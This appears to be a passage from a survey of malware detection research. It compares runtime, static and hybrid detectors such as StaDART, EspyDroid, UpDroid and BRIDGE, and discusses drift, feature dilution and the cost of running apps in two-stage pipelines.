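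Training on traces from users' devices has the largest measured benefit of the defences proposed for runtime detection, nearly tripling the detection rate. But only companies with many consenting customers can collect these traces, and the malware has to run on somebody's computer first. The detectors that Kaya and colleagues tested also read a complete trace, so they can raise an alarm only after the program has finished. An earlier alarm would be based on less evidence. Rastogi and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that an ordinary Android antivirus app is not allowed to watch other apps in this way.

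Sandboxes remain standard in research. For *What Malware Actually Does* (2026), researchers ran 8,047 samples from 37 Windows malware families and from sources of benign software in a sandbox. This is a reasonable way to study what malware can do, but by itself it does not show how a detector would perform on customers' computers.

### Drift and diluted features

A runtime classifier can also fail because malware changes over time and may stop behaving like the malware in its training data. Kaya and colleagues cite earlier research in which malware detectors' performance fell by more than 50% within two years. Moving from sandboxes to real computers caused a larger, immediate shift. When Kaya and colleagues gave their sandbox-trained classifier a tool that rejects unfamiliar traces and set it to reject 10% of ordinary sandbox traces, it rejected 53% of the malware traces and 39% of the benign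 traces from real computers.

Cai and colleagues retrained DroidCat for each period, so its steady scores on apps from 2009 to 2017 don't show how quickly an old classifier would become outdated.

Ordinary activity can also dilute features that measure proportions. Suppose the fake game sends three premium-rate messages in its first minute, making up 1% of the 300 events the monitor logs. After an hour of normal play at the same pace, the log has 18,000 events and the messages make up less than 0.02%. A feature that records whether the app has sent a message to a premium number would have the same value in both logs. The choice between recording proportions and recording presence therefore matters for runtime features, as it did for MaMaDroid's call graphs.

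A malware author could also add harmless activity deliberately. Kaya and colleagues expect their classifiers to be vulnerable to this but did not test it, and Karbab leaves attacks designed against a particular classifier to future work. Cai and colleagues' concern about deliberate changes to system calls therefore applies to these classifiers too, even if they resist code obfuscation.

### Running an app to complete its call graph

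Some hybrid systems run an app to find the information that static analysis is missing and then return to static analysis. Zhauniarovich, Ahmad and colleagues (2015), in *StaDynA*, introduced one such system for reflection and for code that an app loads while running. Ahmad, Costamagna and colleagues (2020), in *StaDART*, presented its successor, which works as follows:

1. A static tool builds the app's call graph and lists every function that uses reflection or loads code.
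2. The system runs the app on a phone, with DroidBot supplying the input, and intercepts each reflective call and each loading of code.
3. For a reflective call, it records the target and the function that made the call, and adds the missing arrow to the graph.
4. For newly loaded code, it copies the file and analyses it from step 1.

In the fake game, static analysis would show only that playLevel() uses reflection. When the game sent a message during the run, StaDART would add an arrow from playLevel() to sendTextMessage(). A detector such as MaMaDroid could then use the completed graph.

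Ahmad and colleagues first tested StaDART on small apps that they had written to hide data leaks behind reflection. They used thirteen of these apps to test call graphs, and StaDART found the hidden calls in all thirteen. The static tool SAAF found them only in the three apps where the names were plain strings, and Androguard found none.

Ahmad and colleagues then ran StaDART on 1,000 popular benign apps and 1,000 malicious ones. The call graph gained at least one function in 80% of the apps. Reflection alone added little, but graphs grew much more when apps loaded new code. Among malicious apps that used code loading, 33% loaded code that needed dangerous permissions the original code had not used, while no benign app did. The difference is probably larger than it would be in an app store, because they had chosen malware from families known to load malicious code.

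StaDART shares the weakness of other runtime tools. Ahmad and colleagues found that DroidBot triggered only a small fraction of the places where apps used reflection or loaded code. They suggest resolving the easy reflective calls statically and using runtime analysis only for the rest. Their experiment measured how much the graphs grew but did not test whether a malware classifier makes fewer mistakes with the larger graphs.

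*Detection of Information Leaks via Reflection in Android Apps* (Gajrani, Li and colleagues, 2017) presents EspyDroid, which adds monitoring code to an app, runs the app and, like DexLego, replaces the reflective calls it has logged with direct ones. The researchers tested it on 28 small benchmark apps with FlowDroid, which traces private data from where an app reads it to where it leaves the phone. FlowDroid found 19 leak paths in the original apps and 47 after EspyDroid had processed them.

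Adding code to an app breaks its digital signature, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that some apps stop running when this happens. StaDART avoids this by intercepting calls on the phone without altering the app.

A later version, *EspyDroid+* (Gajrani, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), first uses static analysis to discard program paths unrelated to reflection. On 660 apps, this removed about 60% of the paths. Static analysis both guides the run and uses its results, which should improve coverage and reduce computation.

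### Code that arrives after installation

Analysis of an app's original file cannot find harmful code that the app downloads from a server. Aktas and Sen collected 2,479 samples of malware that adds code while running. They ran each candidate app in an emulator for 15 minutes and looked for suspicious sequences, such as loading code and then contacting a known malicious server. They kept an app if more than 20 virus scanners also flagged it and most of them agreed on a relevant malware family. Another ten samples passed a manual check although scanners had missed them.

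Their classifier then predicts the family of each malicious app. It uses 65 runtime features, such as the types of private data that leave the phone, and 110 static ones, most of them permissions. One static feature is whether the manifest declares a component that is missing from the installed code, because an app may declare a component that it will download later.

UpDroid's best version identified the correct family for 96.37% of the samples. Two families supply about two thirds of the samples, so the average depends heavily on them. The test included no benign apps, so it did not measure whether the system can tell malware from ordinary software. Aktas and Sen also did not report separate results for static and runtime features, so it is hard to say how much the runtime features contributed.

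UpDroid's accuracy on MalGenome was 97.32%. The purely static DroidSieve had reached 97.79% on the same collection, though with a different split between training and test data. On the Drebin collection, UpDroid reached 96.85%, while DroidScribe, which uses only runtime features, had reached 84%, or 94% with an additional, slower method. Static features do well at identifying malware families when the installed file still contains most of the evidence. Aktas and Sen had also planned to test UpDroid on the obfuscated PRAGuard malware, but the samples would not run in their emulators, so UpDroid's resistance to obfuscation remains unmeasured.

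### One classifier for code and behaviour

Most hybrid detectors need both kinds of evidence for every app. This is a problem when an app will not run or when an analyst has only a sandbox report. Karbab's system, BRIDGE, turns the list of framework functions in an app's code into one text and its sandbox report into another. A language model then converts each text into a list of 1,024 numbers. The model learns to give similar numbers to the two texts of the same app. For app i in a batch, the training penalty is

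−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ),

where sᵢⱼ is the scaled similarity between the code of app i and the report of app j. If an app's own report scores 2 and two other reports score 0, the fraction is 7.39/9.39, or 0.79, and the penalty is 0.24. The penalty shrinks as the app's own report stands out more. A second part of the training brings malicious apps closer to one another and does the same for benign apps.

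Karbab measured the results by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious app gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. A classifier trained only on code reached an AUC of at least 0.975 when tested on sandbox reports, and one trained only on sandbox reports did equally well on code. On malware families that were absent from training, the AUC stayed above 0.91. When either the code or the sandbox report was almost empty, the combined classifier's AUC was at most 0.005 lower than with the other text alone. The same language model without Karbab's training lost 0.06.

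The last result matters most for obfuscation because packing can leave the code text almost empty, and a quiet run can do the same to the sandbox report. A hybrid detector should not let one weak source reduce its accuracy when the other is good, and BRIDGE seems to manage this. It does not help when both are weak, as they would be for a packed app that does nothing suspicious in the sandbox.

A detector with a high AUC can also miss a lot of malware. In one of the sandbox tests by Kaya and colleagues, a detector with an AUC of 0.94 caught 63% of malware at a 1% false alarm rate. Karbab's classifier, which had an AUC of 0.91 on new families, could therefore miss a large share of that malware at a threshold that an app store would accept. Karbab's malware also came from older collections, including Drebin, and the reports came from a sandbox, so the tests do not show how well the classifier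 would work on users' phones.

### The cost of running apps and a two-stage check

Static detectors need seconds per app, but in DL-Droid's tests each phone handled about 100 apps a day, so eight phones took roughly 39 days to run the collection once. At that rate, 100 phones would need 420 days to check the 4.2 million apps on Google Play once. Running each app on three differently configured phones, as Avllazagaj and colleagues recommend for Windows programs, would triple that time.

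The usual reply is to use static analysis for most apps and run only the doubtful ones. If the static stage left 5% of apps undecided, 100 phones could run those in 21 days, or in 63 days if each app ran in three configurations. Antivirus products for Windows already work in stages. Kaya and colleagues give an invented example in which static tools catch 95% of malware and the runtime stage catches 80% of the rest, for a total of 99%. If the runtime stage caught 49% of the rest, as in their own test on real computers, the total would be about 97.5%. At 17%, the runtime stage would add less than one percentage point, for a total of about 96%.

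Kaya and colleagues could not test a complete pipeline because they had traces but few of the program files. They recommend collecting data sets with both. Until such data sets exist, the overall detection rate, number of false alarms and cost of a two-stage system remain estimates.

Whether a combined system catches disguised malware depends heavily on how its static stage decides which apps are doubtful. In the toy classifier, the original fake game scores 2.5 against a threshold of 2.0, and the version that hides its call by reflection scores 1.0. A rule that sends apps with scores between 1.5 and 2.5 to the runtime stage would run the original game and pass the disguised one as safe.

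The static stage could instead send the runtime stage every app that loads code while running or has reflective calls that static analysis cannot resolve. Demontis and colleagues suggested this for code loading. The rule would include the disguised game, but also many harmless apps. In the newer of DroidSieve's two benign collections, 32% of apps loaded code dynamically. If the same share held on Google Play, the rule would send about 1.3 million apps to the runtime stage, and 100 phones would need more than four months to run each app once.
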